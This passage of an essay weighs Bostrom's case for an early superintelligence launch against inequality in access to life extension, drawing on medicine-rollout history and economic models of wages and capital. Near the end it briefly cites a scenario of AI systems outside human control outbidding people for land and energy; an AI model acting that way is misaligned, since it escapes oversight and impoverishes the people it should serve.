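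Averaging the square roots of people's remaining years and squaring the result gives 89 years, about half the plain average of 176. Success is then as good as giving everyone 89 years. Inequality affects only the value of success, because extinction leaves everyone with zero years and never launching leaves everyone with 40. The highest acceptable risk of extinction is therefore 1 − 40/89, or about 55%, compared with 77% using the plain average. If only a hundredth of the population gets the treatment, success is as good as giving everyone 44 years, and the acceptable risk is about 9%, compared with 25% using the plain average.

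The criterion gives the same answer for the lottery and the list, since success leads to the same distribution in both cases. It can therefore reject a gamble that everyone would want to take. At a 60% risk of extinction, the lottery would raise each person's life expectancy from 40 years to about 70. But under the criterion the lottery is worth only 0.4 × 89, or about 36 years, which is less than 40, so the criterion ranks it below not launching. Defenders of the ex ante Pareto principle would object that this overrides a unanimous preference for the sake of equality.

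The result also depends heavily on how much inequality matters. If a tenth of the population gets the treatment, replacing the square root with the more egalitarian function −1/*u* lowers the equivalent to 44 years and the acceptable risk to about 10%. Fleurbaey's rank-based family is another option, which gives larger weights to people in lower positions. With one natural choice of weights, the value of an outcome is the expected years of the worse-off of two people drawn at random. The probability that both are treated is *a*², so the equivalent is 40 + 1,360*a*² years. When *a* is 0.1, the equivalent is 53.6 years and the acceptable risk is 25%. Someone who gave absolute priority to the worst off would accept no risk unless everyone got the treatment.

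### Caution about risk and dislike of inequality

With a tenth of the population treated, the acceptable risk was 56% using the exponent of 0.74 and 55% using the square root. The similarity is a coincidence. The exponent describes how much people value extra years of their own, so it affects the acceptable risk even if everyone is treated, while the square root has no effect in that case because it describes how much weight to give to people who have less than others.

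Bostrom illustrates a similar distinction with a hundred-dollar bill. A poor person usually benefits more from the money than a rich person does. But suppose the rich person is out of cash and needs a taxi home, so that both would benefit equally. On the prioritarian view, it would still be better if the poor person had it.

The results in the last column include both concerns without counting either twice. Raising each person's years to the power 0.74 gives their well-being, and the square root is then used to find the equally distributed equivalent.

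| Share of people treated | All years count equally | Extra years worth less | Concern for equality | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 93% | 97% | 93% |
| 50% | 94% | 87% | 92% | 82% |
| 10% | 77% | 56% | 55% | 38% |
| 1% | 25% | 11% | 9% | 5% |

The usual ex post method mixes the two concerns. With plain years and a tenth of people treated, it lowers the acceptable risk further, from 55% to about 33%. This drop comes from the extra caution about shared risks that Fleurbaey objects to.

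### Bostrom's prioritarian argument

Concern for the worse off can also favour taking the risk. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch, because they have fewer years left or a lower quality of life, and more to gain from a successful one. Old and sick people are also less able to wait for a safer launch. He concludes that if the interests of the worse off get extra weight, the best launch date is earlier than if everyone's interests counted equally.

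Bostrom says that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though poor countries have younger populations. If poor people had more years left, they would have more to lose, which might undermine the argument. He says life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The difference in age makes the gap in average remaining years much narrower, but he gives no figure for it.

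It is less obvious that old people are worse off than young people, since they have already had more life. Bostrom considers several ways of taking age into account:

- **Years remaining.** Old people have fewer years left, so they count as worse off. This favours an earlier launch.
- **Years already lived.** Young people count as worse off, which favours a later launch. Bostrom rejects this measure. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a therapy that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and he doubts that the younger child has a stronger claim to it.
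- **Total lifespan.** The 10-year-old and the 20-year-old now have equal claims. In rich countries, Bostrom expects people around 80 to have the shortest total lifespans, since younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress and centenarians have already lived longer than most people will. This also favours an earlier launch there, but the effect in poor countries is unclear because of high infant mortality.
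- **A full cup.** On this view, dying before about 70 is bad, but living much longer adds little. The best launch date would then be significantly later, because young people could lose the years that matter and nobody would gain much from living to 1,400.

Bostrom thinks the idea of a full cup is attractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which successful AI could remove. Even under present conditions, many old people want to go on living. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. But the study asked only about one more year, so it is weak evidence about the value of a thousandth year of life.

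### Testing the argument with unequal access

To see how far the argument depends on access, suppose that poor people have 30 years left on average and rich people have 45. These figures are only illustrations. If *L* is the life expectancy of a group without superintelligence, its acceptable risk is

1 − *L*/(*L* + (1,400 − *L*)*a*).

If everyone is certain to get life extension, the poor accept a risk of up to 97.9% and the rich up to 96.8%. Bostrom is right that the poor have less to lose, but the difference in the risk they accept is small. If the poor have a 1% chance of access and the rich have a 90% chance, the poor accept a risk of only about 31%, while the rich accept about 96%.

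His argument is mainly about timing, so we can also put these figures into his model of waiting. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. Each group wants to launch when the benefit of making AI a little safer no longer outweighs the deaths that occur in the meantime.

| | Poor | Rich |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk, certain access for all | 97.9% | 96.8% |
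| Acceptable risk, access of 1% and 90% | 31% | 96% |
| Preferred wait, certain access for all | 7.2 years | 10.3 years |
| Preferred wait, access of 1% and 90% | 18.0 years | 10.4 years |

If everyone is certain to get life extension, the poor want to launch AI about three years before the rich do, as Bostrom's argument predicts, but if access is unequal, they want to launch it more than seven years after the rich do. Poor people still die sooner while everyone waits, but when access is unequal, launching now does little to prevent that.

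In this example, the poor accept more risk than the rich only if their chance of access is at least about two-thirds as high as the rich's. A lower quality of life makes the poor more willing to take risks, but it doesn't eliminate the difference between the two groups. If each year of a poor person's life were now half as good as a rich person's, and treatment would make the two equal, the poor would accept a risk of up to 48% with a 1% chance of access.

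Giving priority to the poor doesn't mean adopting their limit, because the gains of the rich still count. Suppose nine people in ten are poor, everyone's years are equally good, and access is again 1% for the poor and 90% for the rich. Under Fleurbaey's criterion with the square root function, the acceptable risk is about 58%, well above the poor's own limit of 31%. With the more egalitarian function −1/*u*, it is about 7%. This is lower than even the poor would choose, because the criterion also counts the inequality between the few poor people who get the treatment and the many who don't.

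These results depend on the assumption that poor people have so little access. Bostrom acknowledged on LessWrong that it would be hard for longevity medicine developed before superintelligence to make a global difference if it were expensive. Superintelligence might make treatment much cheaper, which would restore most of the strength of his prioritarian argument. If prices stayed high, the people he wants to help by recommending an earlier launch would have the most reason to oppose it.

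## Would life-extending treatments reach everyone now alive?

The 1% and 90% chances of access in the last example were made up, because nobody can measure the price of a treatment that doesn't exist or count the people who would get it. But present gaps in lifespan offer indirect evidence, as does the record of how earlier medicines spread from people who could pay for them to people who couldn't.

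### Present gaps in length of life

Life expectancy at birth is the average number of years newborns would live if this year's death rates never changed. *Life Expectancy by Country, 2026* (Visic) lists United Nations projections for 2026 of 73.8 years for the world, 86.7 for Monaco and 55.0 for Nigeria. The World Health Organization's *World report on social determinants of health equity, 2025* gives a similar gap of 33 years between the countries with the highest and lowest life expectancy.

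Life expectancy also varies widely within rich countries. *The Association Between Income and Life Expectancy in the United States, 2001-2014* (Chetty, Stepner and colleagues, 2016) found that the richest 1% of American men could expect to live 14.6 years longer than the poorest 1%. For women the difference was 10.1 years. Between 2001 and 2014, life expectancy rose by 2.34 years for men in the top 5% of incomes and by 0.32 years for men in the bottom 5%. For women, it rose by 2.91 years in the top 5% and by about two weeks in the bottom 5%.

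The gaps have widened since then, though later studies measure them differently. *Ten Americas* (Dwyer-Lindgren, Baumann and colleagues, 2024) divides the US population into ten groups by race, place and income. The gap in life expectancy between the longest-lived and shortest-lived groups grew from 12.6 years in 2000 to 15.8 in 2019, then to 20.4 in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. In California, the gap between rich and poor neighbourhoods grew by four years between 2019 and 2021, according to VCU News' *Income-based life expectancy gap in California grew by 4 years from 2019-2021* (2022). Even in Sweden, which has universal health care, richer people have gained more years than poorer people since the 1960s, though every income group has gained some, according to *The rising income gradient in life expectancy in Sweden over six decades*, which draws on records of 9.4 million people.

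These figures are weaker evidence about access to medicine than they look. WHO argues that housing, education and work affect health more than health care does. In the ten Americas, the group with the highest income in most years ranked only fourth or fifth in life expectancy before the pandemic. A drug that stopped ageing might help a poor smoker in bad housing nearly as much as a rich non-smoker, if both got it. However, the Swedish figures suggest that free health care alone doesn't give everyone an equally long life.

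### How four treatments spread

Antiretroviral drugs stop HIV from multiplying. In 1996 doctors in rich countries began to prescribe them in combinations of three, and the US death rate from HIV fell by nearly half within a year. The combinations cost $10,000 or more per patient per year, and most people with HIV lived in sub-Saharan Africa. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version for $350 a year. Even so, WHO estimated that at the end of 2003 only about 400,000 of the roughly six million people in low- and middle-income countries who urgently needed the drugs were taking them. According to UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV, about two million people died of AIDS in 2004, the worst year of the epidemic.

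HIV treatment spread quickly once foreign donors paid for it, chiefly through the Global Fund and PEPFAR, a US programme that began in 2003. By the end of 2024, UNAIDS counted 31.6 million people on treatment out of 40.8 million with HIV, and the standard pill cost less than $45 a year. It had taken 28 years to reach 77% of the people who needed the drugs, and 630,000 people still died of AIDS-related illnesses that year.

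COVID-19 vaccines spread much faster. Britain began its vaccination campaign on 8 December 2020, and the first shipment from COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, reached Ghana eleven weeks later. But the early shipments were small. At the end of 2021, most people in rich countries had received two doses, while fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received even one. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson and colleagues, 2022) used a model of the epidemic to estimate that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year, and that about 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had met WHO's target of vaccinating 40% of its population by the end of 2021. The pandemic's deadliest year was 2021, with 10.4 million more deaths than past trends would predict, according to WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026).

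GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, are at an earlier stage. US regulators approved semaglutide, the best known, for diabetes in 2017 and for obesity in 2021. Its US list price was about $1,000 a month for several years, although by early 2026 Americans paying cash could buy some versions for $150 to $350. *Estimated Sustainable Cost-Based Prices for Diabetes Medicines* (Barber and colleagues, 2024) calculated that manufacturers could sell it at a profit for less than $5 a month. Its main patents ran out in India, China and Brazil in March 2026, so other companies can sell copies there, but US patents last into the 2030s. WHO projected in December 2025 that fewer than a tenth of the people who could benefit from GLP-1 drugs would receive them by 2030.

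The two gene therapies for sickle-cell disease have reached very few patients. US regulators approved both in December 2023. Their list prices were $2.2 million and $3.1 million. Doctors collect a patient's blood stem cells and send them to a specialised factory, which alters the cells' genes. The patient then has chemotherapy to make room for the altered cells, followed by several weeks in hospital. Casgevy, the cheaper of the two, had reached only a few dozen patients by September 2025. About 7.7 million people have the disease, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa, and the Global Burden of Disease study linked it to 376,000 deaths in 2021.

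### Why people had to wait

Patents and prices explain much of the delay in treating HIV. The price of treatment fell by more than 95% between 1996 and 2001 without any scientific breakthrough, because India did not then grant patents on medicines themselves and its companies could copy them. Semaglutide's price has also stayed far above the cost of production while one company has controlled the supply. But rich buyers don't always pay the most. South Africa agreed to pay $5.25 a dose for AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine when the European Union was paying a little over $2.

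Manufacturing was a bigger problem than price for COVID-19 vaccines, since for most of 2021 there weren't enough doses for everyone. Even in the United States, semaglutide was officially in shortage until February 2025. New factories take years to build, and the buyers who order first usually get the first output.

Governments made the vaccine shortage worse for other countries by keeping doses at home. COVAX had planned to rely heavily on the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, but when India's own epidemic surged in the spring of 2021, the country halted most exports until the autumn. More money for COVAX could not have released those doses. A government with the first supplies of a treatment for ageing would face similar pressure to treat its own citizens first.

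Regulation delays access for everyone at first, and for longer in some countries than in others. Companies often seek approval in the richest markets first, and poorer countries may then wait for their own regulators or for WHO to review the product. Trials of treatments for ageing could be especially slow because the benefit might take decades to appear. Bostrom doubts that AI systems slightly less capable than superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because new medicines need long trials and then more time to reach people worldwide. His main model doesn't apply the same delay to superintelligence itself.

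Even a cheap, plentiful and legal medicine needs people to deliver it. Hydroxyurea, a pill that reduces the complications of sickle-cell disease, has had US approval since 1998 and costs little, but only a small minority of African patients take it. Many have never been diagnosed, and those who start the drug need regular blood tests. WHO expects a worldwide shortage of about 11 million health workers by 2030, mostly in poorer countries. Basic records are missing too. WHO received information about the cause of death for only about 21 million of the 61 million people who died in 2023.

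Political leaders can also refuse an available treatment. South Africa's government questioned whether HIV causes AIDS and was slow to provide antiretrovirals. *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (Chigwedere et al., 2008) estimates that more than 330,000 people died because of the delay between 2000 and 2005.

### What a delay would cost

In Bostrom's 40-year model, about 22% of people without treatment would die during a 10-year wait, 39% during a 20-year wait and 53% during a 30-year wait. If a treatment for ageing took as long to spread as antiretrovirals did, about half of the people due to receive it last would die before they got it.

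The model overstates the early losses, though. Its constant death rate of 1/40 would mean about 200 million deaths a year in a world of 8.2 billion people, more than three times the 61 million that WHO estimates. Forty years is a reasonable average for the time people have left, but most of them will die towards the end of that period, when they are old. At the current pace, about 600 million people, or roughly 7% of those now living, would die during a ten-year delay for the whole world. For the same reason, Bostrom's calculations overstate the harm from the first years of a pause for safety research.

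A person's chance of living until treatment arrives depends heavily on age. Suppose the yearly risk of death is 2% at age 70 and doubles with every eight years of age, which is close to the pattern among adults in rich countries. The table compares the share of people who would die before treatment arrived.

| Length of delay | 40-year model | Aged 30 now | Aged 50 now | Aged 70 now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
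| 10 years | 22% | 1% | 5% | 27% |
| 20 years | 39% | 3% | 17% | 66% |
| 30 years | 53% | 9% | 40% | 94% |

Most 30-year-olds would survive a 30-year wait for treatment, but hardly any 70-year-olds would. The countries that usually wait longest have young populations (half of all Africans are under 20), so a smaller share of their people would die during a delay than the model implies. But death rates at most ages are higher in those countries, and old people there would be the least likely to live long enough to be treated. Bostrom argues that old people and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch, but people who are both would benefit only if treatment followed very soon after the launch.

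### The case for abundance

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has made the most detailed argument that such delays would be short. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicts that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He expects this to include cures for most diseases and perhaps a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years. Most people now alive might then survive until further advances let them live as long as they want, though he says there is no guarantee that biology allows it.

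Amodei thinks regulation would delay life-extending treatments less than people expect. Trials today are long partly because most new drugs work only slightly better than existing ones, so researchers need thousands of patients to detect the difference. A treatment with a large effect is easier to test. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. AI might also find reliable biological markers of ageing, so that trials of treatments for ageing wouldn't have to last decades.

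Within development, Amodei is perhaps most optimistic about distributing health treatments in poor countries. Health campaigns have already eradicated smallpox and nearly eradicated polio, and AI could plan such campaigns better and organise the deliveries. New technology can also simplify delivery. Patients need malaria drugs each time they catch the disease, whereas a vaccine that worked after one dose would require only one visit. Releasing genetically altered mosquitoes might protect people without any visits. Amodei guesses that "maybe 50%" of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He suggests aiming to make the developing world substantially healthier by then than rich countries are today.

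He gives two reasons why long life would not remain "only for the rich" within rich countries. Markets usually bring down the price of valuable technologies, as they did with mobile phones, and voters would demand access to treatments that could change their lives so much. He also expects better health to make pensions and medical care for the old less of a burden. A government that paid for rejuvenation might recover much of the cost, since it would spend less on chronic illness and collect taxes from people who would otherwise have retired.

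Superintelligence could also make the treatments themselves much cheaper. It could do most of the research, choose designs that are easy to manufacture, and run factories with little human labour. If several companies had such systems, each could develop its own treatment, and competition could push prices down even before patents expired. How much this matters is easy to see from today's prices. The world produces goods and services worth roughly $115 trillion a year:

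- At $45 a year, the price of HIV treatment, treating all 8.2 billion people would cost about $370 billion, or 0.3% of world output.
- At $1,000 a month, semaglutide's old list price, it would cost $98 trillion a year, or 86%.
- At $2.2 million each, the price of Casgevy, a single round would cost as much as the world produces in 157 years.

Economic growth would also help, but even very rapid growth would not make an expensive treatment affordable to most people in sub-Saharan Africa. In what Amodei calls a dream scenario, poor countries' economies grow by 20% a year, which would make them about six times as large within a decade. If the population stayed the same, sub-Saharan Africa's output per person would rise from about $2,000 to around $12,000, the old US price of a year of semaglutide. A cheap treatment, however, would be affordable there almost immediately.

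Amodei is less confident that AI can fix economies than that it can invent cures, and he cites corruption, weak institutions and people who refuse treatment as obstacles. He writes that poorer countries would not catch up fully in the first few years. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he seems more worried about who would share in the gains. He describes a possible world where much of the wealth gathers in Silicon Valley and other regions fall behind. He also criticises wealthy people who have become cynical about philanthropy, pointing out that PEPFAR and the Gates Foundation have saved tens of millions of lives.

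The later essay also weakens one of the reasons for optimism. Amodei expects that AI will eventually be able to do everything people do. If so, a government would gain little tax revenue from healthy workers, because it would have little need of workers. It would still save money on medical care, and elected governments would still have to answer to voters. But an undemocratic government that drew its income from machines would have much less reason to keep its people young. (How far ordinary people would have any economic power left depends on who owns the AI, which is the subject of the next section.)

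People who work on health in poor countries have responded to such optimism with sympathy and some doubt. In *GenAI for global health*, Stake and Mateen (2024) call themselves AI optimists and say they were excited by Amodei's essay, but they see a wide gap between his vision and current care. According to Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development*, the effects will depend on what is holding a country back and whether AI can help. For example, AI might design a better pill for sickle-cell disease without finding the children who need it. But a cheap AI system that could diagnose patients and interpret blood tests would help with the shortage of trained staff that now keeps the existing drug hydroxyurea from many of these children.

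Amodei's 50% forecast refers to health benefits in general, but one way to apply it to life extension is to suppose that half of the people in the poorest countries would get treatment after ten years and the others never would. In the 40-year model, 78% of people survive a ten-year wait, so each person's chance of being treated is roughly 39%. If treatment gives them 1,400 years, the acceptable risk of extinction is 93%, compared with 97% when everyone is treated at once. But Amodei predicts a lifespan of 150 years, which would leave a typical 30-year-old with 120 more years. In that case, the acceptable risk is 67% with certain access and 44% with a 39% chance of access.

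### Which precedent fits?

In *Life Extension and Civic Virtue*, the philosopher Blake (2025) expects the first people to get life extension to be disproportionately wealthy. He points out that richer Americans with diabetes already have better access to GLP-1 drugs than poorer ones, and that studies have found similar patterns for malaria and cancer drugs. He assumes that the treatments will arrive in a world much like ours, because they are coming too quickly for societies to become more equal first. That assumption is reasonable for the gene therapies and drugs he has in mind, which are now in development, but less safe for treatments that come from superintelligence, which might transform the economy at the same time.

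The form of the treatment would also affect who gets it. Nobody knows whether rejuvenation would come as a pill, a series of procedures or something else, and each possibility has different precedents in the history of access to medicine.

| Form of treatment | Closest precedent | Likely obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| A single dose that keeps without refrigeration | Smallpox vaccine | Early shortages, export limits, refusal |
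| Pills or injections for life | HIV drugs, GLP-1 drugs | Patents, permanent funding, reliable supply |
| Repeated procedures in hospital | Kidney dialysis | Staff, equipment, distance from a hospital |
| Cells altered for each patient | Sickle-cell gene therapies | All of these, plus specialised factories |

A single-dose treatment would be the easiest to give to everyone, because a health worker would have to find each person only once. Smallpox, Amodei's own example of success, can be used to argue for either a slow or a fast rollout. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, and the last natural case was in 1977, but most of that time passed before anyone seriously tried to vaccinate the whole world. Once WHO began an intensive campaign in 1967, with a freeze-dried vaccine that could survive hot weather, eradication took only about ten years.

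Smallpox and COVID-19 are contagious, so rich countries protected their own citizens by helping to vaccinate everyone else. Ageing is not contagious, so the spread of vaccines is probably too hopeful a guide to how generous rich countries would be with a treatment for it, even if the treatment were just as easy to deliver.

To live for 1,400 years, people would probably need repeated treatments throughout their lives rather than a single dose. Those who depended on somebody else to pay would be in a similar position to HIV patients who rely on foreign aid today. In early 2025 the US government froze most of its foreign aid, and UNAIDS warned that a complete collapse of US-funded HIV services could cause four million additional deaths by 2029. Someone who received rejuvenation for 50 years and then lost it would start to age again and would gain far less than the model assumes.

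Personalised cells would be the hardest to provide with present methods, but superintelligence might also make the most difference here. Casgevy is expensive partly because skilled people have to handle each patient's cells separately, and some of that work could be automated. Researchers are also trying to edit blood stem cells inside the body with an injection. If this works, patients would no longer need chemotherapy or have their cells processed in a factory, and the treatment could become more like a vaccine.

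The precedents can't show how much of the delay would remain if intelligence and labour were almost free. In all of them, scarce human experts did the research, and people built the factories and staffed the clinics. Superintelligence might remove those limits within a few years, which would make the time it took to treat HIV a poor guide. But the price of HIV drugs fell because companies in another country were able and legally allowed to copy them. If one company or government had the only superintelligence, there might be no competitor like Cipla to offer the same treatment for less.

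## Who would own the wealth and control the technology?

Whether people can afford a treatment depends on their income as well as its price. Most adults live on wages, their own or a relative's. If machines could do every job more cheaply than people, far more of the world's income would go to owners of capital, meaning the machines, land, buildings and company shares that bring in money whether or not their owners work.

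People without capital might still get richer, but more slowly than those who own it, leaving them a smaller share of a larger total. Their income might instead stagnate or fall. Economists disagree about which is most likely, largely because they make different assumptions about what would still be scarce once labour was plentiful.

### What happens to wages

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) describe two ways new technology makes incomes less equal. Inventors can charge more than their costs if patents, secrecy or weak competition protect them. New technology also changes the value of other people's work and property.

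Their model of the effect on wages combines ordinary capital, *K*, with labour. Some of the labour is human, *H*, and some comes from machines, *M*, each of which does the work of one person. Output is

*Y* = *F*(*K*, *H* + *M*),

and doubling both capital and labour doubles it. Firms pay workers what one more worker would add to output. An extra machine therefore lowers the wage and raises the return on capital, which has become scarcer relative to labour. With subscripts for rates of change, the two effects satisfy

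(*H* + *M*)*F*ₗₗ + *KF*ₖₗ = 0.

(*H* + *M*)*F*ₗₗ is the loss to existing labour and *KF*ₖₗ is the gain to existing capital. The two terms cancel out, so owners of capital gain exactly what existing workers and machines lose. The machine's own earnings go to whoever owns it.

For example, suppose output is the square root of capital multiplied by labour, and an economy starts with 100 units of capital and 100 human workers.

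| | Output | Wage | Total paid to people | Their share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0.50 | 50 | 50% |
| 300 machine workers arrive | 200 | 0.25 | 25 | 12.5% |
| Capital then grows to 400 | 400 | 0.50 | 50 | 12.5% |

When the machines arrive, output doubles and wages halve. The return on capital also doubles, so investors add more capital, and by the time it has quadrupled, wages are back where they started. Workers' share of output is the same at that point as it was just after the machines arrived, although their wage has doubled. Labour's share of income gets most of the attention in this debate, but it is a poor guide to whether workers can pay their bills.

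Wages recover only because investors can produce more capital. If *K* is land, nobody can make more of it, and the economy stays in the middle row. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that when something essential can't be reproduced, real wages fall and its owners eventually receive all the gains. Even if workers' pay holds steady, they can end up worse off when richer people bid up the price of land for housing.

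In the middle row, the owners of ordinary capital receive 100, up from 50. They could give workers 25 to restore their old income and still be better off than before. Korinek and Stiglitz stress that such compensation is often possible but doesn't happen by itself. They think it is rational for workers to oppose the technology if they expect to lose and don't expect compensation.

### Could everyone's wages rise?

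Restrepo (2025) is more hopeful about pay in *We Won't be Missed*. He is a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, and he assumes that AI can eventually do all valuable work if it has enough computing power. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with energy production. In his model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some other jobs, perhaps in hospitality or live performance.

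If every job is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *C*),

where *Q* is the supply of compute, *C* is the amount of compute it would take to replace all human workers, and *A* is the output from one unit of compute. A worker earns *A* times the compute needed to replace them. Their wage stays above zero because running the AI uses compute that could do something else. But *Q* keeps growing and *C* does not, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

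Restrepo nevertheless proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. Suppose 1% of workers, with a typical mix of skills, moved to a zone without AI and worked as they used to. They would produce as much as 1% of workers did before AI. The rest of the economy would lose what they had been producing, which in a competitive market equals their wages. If they produced more in the zone than they had earned outside it, the move would increase total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so their current wages must be at least as high as their old ones.

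The proof requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce inputs. Workers in the zone would also need land and energy, and would have to bid for them against the AI economy. Restrepo recognises this and replies that combined income from wages and land would still rise, but that might not help someone who owns no land. He also expects AI to make land and energy less scarce, which seems plausible for energy but less so for land in places where people want to live.

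His result also concerns total wages, so some workers' pay could still fall. If a lack of compute limits automation, total wages rise smoothly, although people whose tasks AI takes over earn less for a time. If a lack of new algorithms limits it, a worker's pay can drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that only people with their skills could do.

### Who owns the capital?

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 paper by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, revisits Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth becomes more concentrated over time because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when capital needed workers to use it. A worker has little use for a third hammer, so as owners accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. They expect that once machines can do all the work without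 human workers, capital will keep its value as it accumulates, and its share of income will rise from the historical 20–40% towards 100%.

Capital is distributed much less equally than income. Trammell and Patel measure this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The wealthiest 1% of households own 54% of the shares held by American households, and the bottom half own 1%. Many households in the bottom half own a home, but Trammell and Patel don't expect a modest house to gain much value from automation because it isn't used to build or run AI.

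Small investors may also be unable to buy shares in the most valuable AI companies while those companies are private. Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold about 19% today. Founders, early employees and large funds can own shares in a young private company, but most people have to wait until it sells shares to the public. Its fastest growth may be over by then.

Longer lives could make the concentration of wealth worse. Fortunes now break up partly because their owners die and their heirs spend the money. Suppose a rich investor earns 5% a year and a poorer one earns 4%, and neither spends any of it. After 100 years, the richer investor's fortune has grown 2.6 times as much as the other's. After 1,400 years, the lifespan in Bostrom's example, it has grown about 650,000 times as much. This difference in returns is unlikely to last 1,400 years, but life extension would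 remove one thing that now interrupts it.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income could rise to perhaps 70% or 80%, but doubts that it would approach 100%. His argument uses the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far firms switch from workers to machines when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. Most estimates put it below one, in which case accumulating capital lowers capital's share, but AI may push it above one, in which case accumulation raises the share. For the share to reach 100% this way, however, capital must keep growing faster than labour income forever. Investors will fund that growth only if the return always covers their machines' loss in value plus a reward for waiting. AI hardware goes out of date quickly, so if it loses 30% of its value each year and savers want 3%, the return must stay above 33% however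 much capital exists.

Albrecht also writes that labour would become worthless if machines were perfect substitutes for it. This doesn't follow, since in Korinek and Stiglitz's model machines are perfect substitutes for workers but wages stay above zero. A person can still charge up to what the equivalent machine would cost, though that could be very little if machines become cheap.

Albrecht's other objection is that taxing capital, the remedy Trammell and Patel favour, would hurt workers, because savers would invest less and wages would fall. He is right about wages, but a tax can still help workers if they receive the revenue. In the example above, suppose investors insist on the same return after tax and the number of machine workers doesn't change. A 20% tax on the return to ordinary capital would then cut the wage from 0.50 to 0.40. The tax would raise 32, and if the government gave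 this to the human workers, their total income would be 72 instead of 50.

The models differ in what they assume about taxes, ownership and prices, which accounts for much of their disagreement.

| Model | Taxes | Ownership | Prices | Person living on wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Stiglitz, capital can grow | None | Others own the capital | Land for housing gets no dearer | No gain |
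| Korinek and Stiglitz, land is scarce | None | Others own the land | Land becomes much dearer | Absolute loss |
| Restrepo | None | Others own the compute | Competitive, with nothing else scarce | Smaller share of a larger total, though some lose |
| Trammell and Patel | Same rate for everyone | Unequal now, more so later | Return on capital stays high | Share falls towards zero |
| Albrecht | A tax on capital lowers wages | Not modelled | Return on capital falls as it accumulates | Smaller share, but not zero |

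Trammell and Patel's forecast, which sounds the bleakest, is mostly about relative incomes. They note that wages could be very high in absolute terms even after full automation. Someone with a tiny share of an enormous economy might easily afford rejuvenation if it were priced like today's HIV drugs. That person would struggle to afford it if the treatment depended on something scarce that rich people were also bidding for, such as places in a clinic.

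All these forecasts also assume that people would keep owning the capital. In a reply to Trammell and Patel, a reader argues that AI systems would understand new kinds of investment better than human owners do, and that the human share of capital would fall to roughly zero. Korinek and Stiglitz describe a scenario in which AI systems outside human control outbid people for land and energy. Even people who started out rich could then become poor if they had sold their land.

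### Whole countries without capital

A government can at least tax the winners within its own country to help the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, point out that no institution can do this for the whole world, so entire countries could become poorer. Developing countries mostly sell labour and natural resources, and AI may reduce the demand for both.

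Their simplest model has a country that exports natural resources, *N*, to richer countries, which combine them with skilled labour, *L*, to produce

*Y* = *L*^γ *N*^(1−γ).

If new technology saves resources and cuts a resource exporter's share of world output from 10% to 5%, world output has to double for the exporter to be as well off as before. With any smaller increase, the exporting country loses while the world gets richer. Korinek and Stiglitz think some countries, including China, have changed their economies enough to be among the winners.

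Trammell and Patel expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they could import equipment for their underused workers. If machines no longer need workers, this advantage disappears, and countries' relative incomes depend mostly on how much capital they had to begin with. Natural resources would not close the gap soon. They earn about 5% of world income, so even if the poorest countries owned all of them, those countries' share of world income might not exceed 5% for a long time. In the model with scarce land, by contrast, landowners get all the gains. The two predictions are compatible if land becomes the main constraint only after a long period of growth, but people now living would mostly experience the earlier period, at least without life extension.

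### Why would governments provide for people they don't need?

Governments can redistribute almost any amount of wealth, but *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI would weaken their reasons for doing so. Governments now depend on people who work and pay taxes, so they have a reason to build schools and keep citizens healthy. Workers can also strike or emigrate, and employers have to compete for them. If most government revenue comes from a few AI companies, people lose this bargaining power along with their wages.

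Drago and Laine compare such a government to one that relies on oil revenue. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied about 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies roughly 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. A government with that kind of income doesn't need a productive population, and many resource-rich countries have remained very poor. AI could be worse than oil in this respect, because it wouldn't run out and could also replace the soldiers and officials that an oil-rich government still has to pay.

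But countries with similar resources have treated their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each country throughout. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences largely to whether rulers feared being overthrown. Norway already had a democracy and a competent civil service before oil was found there, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

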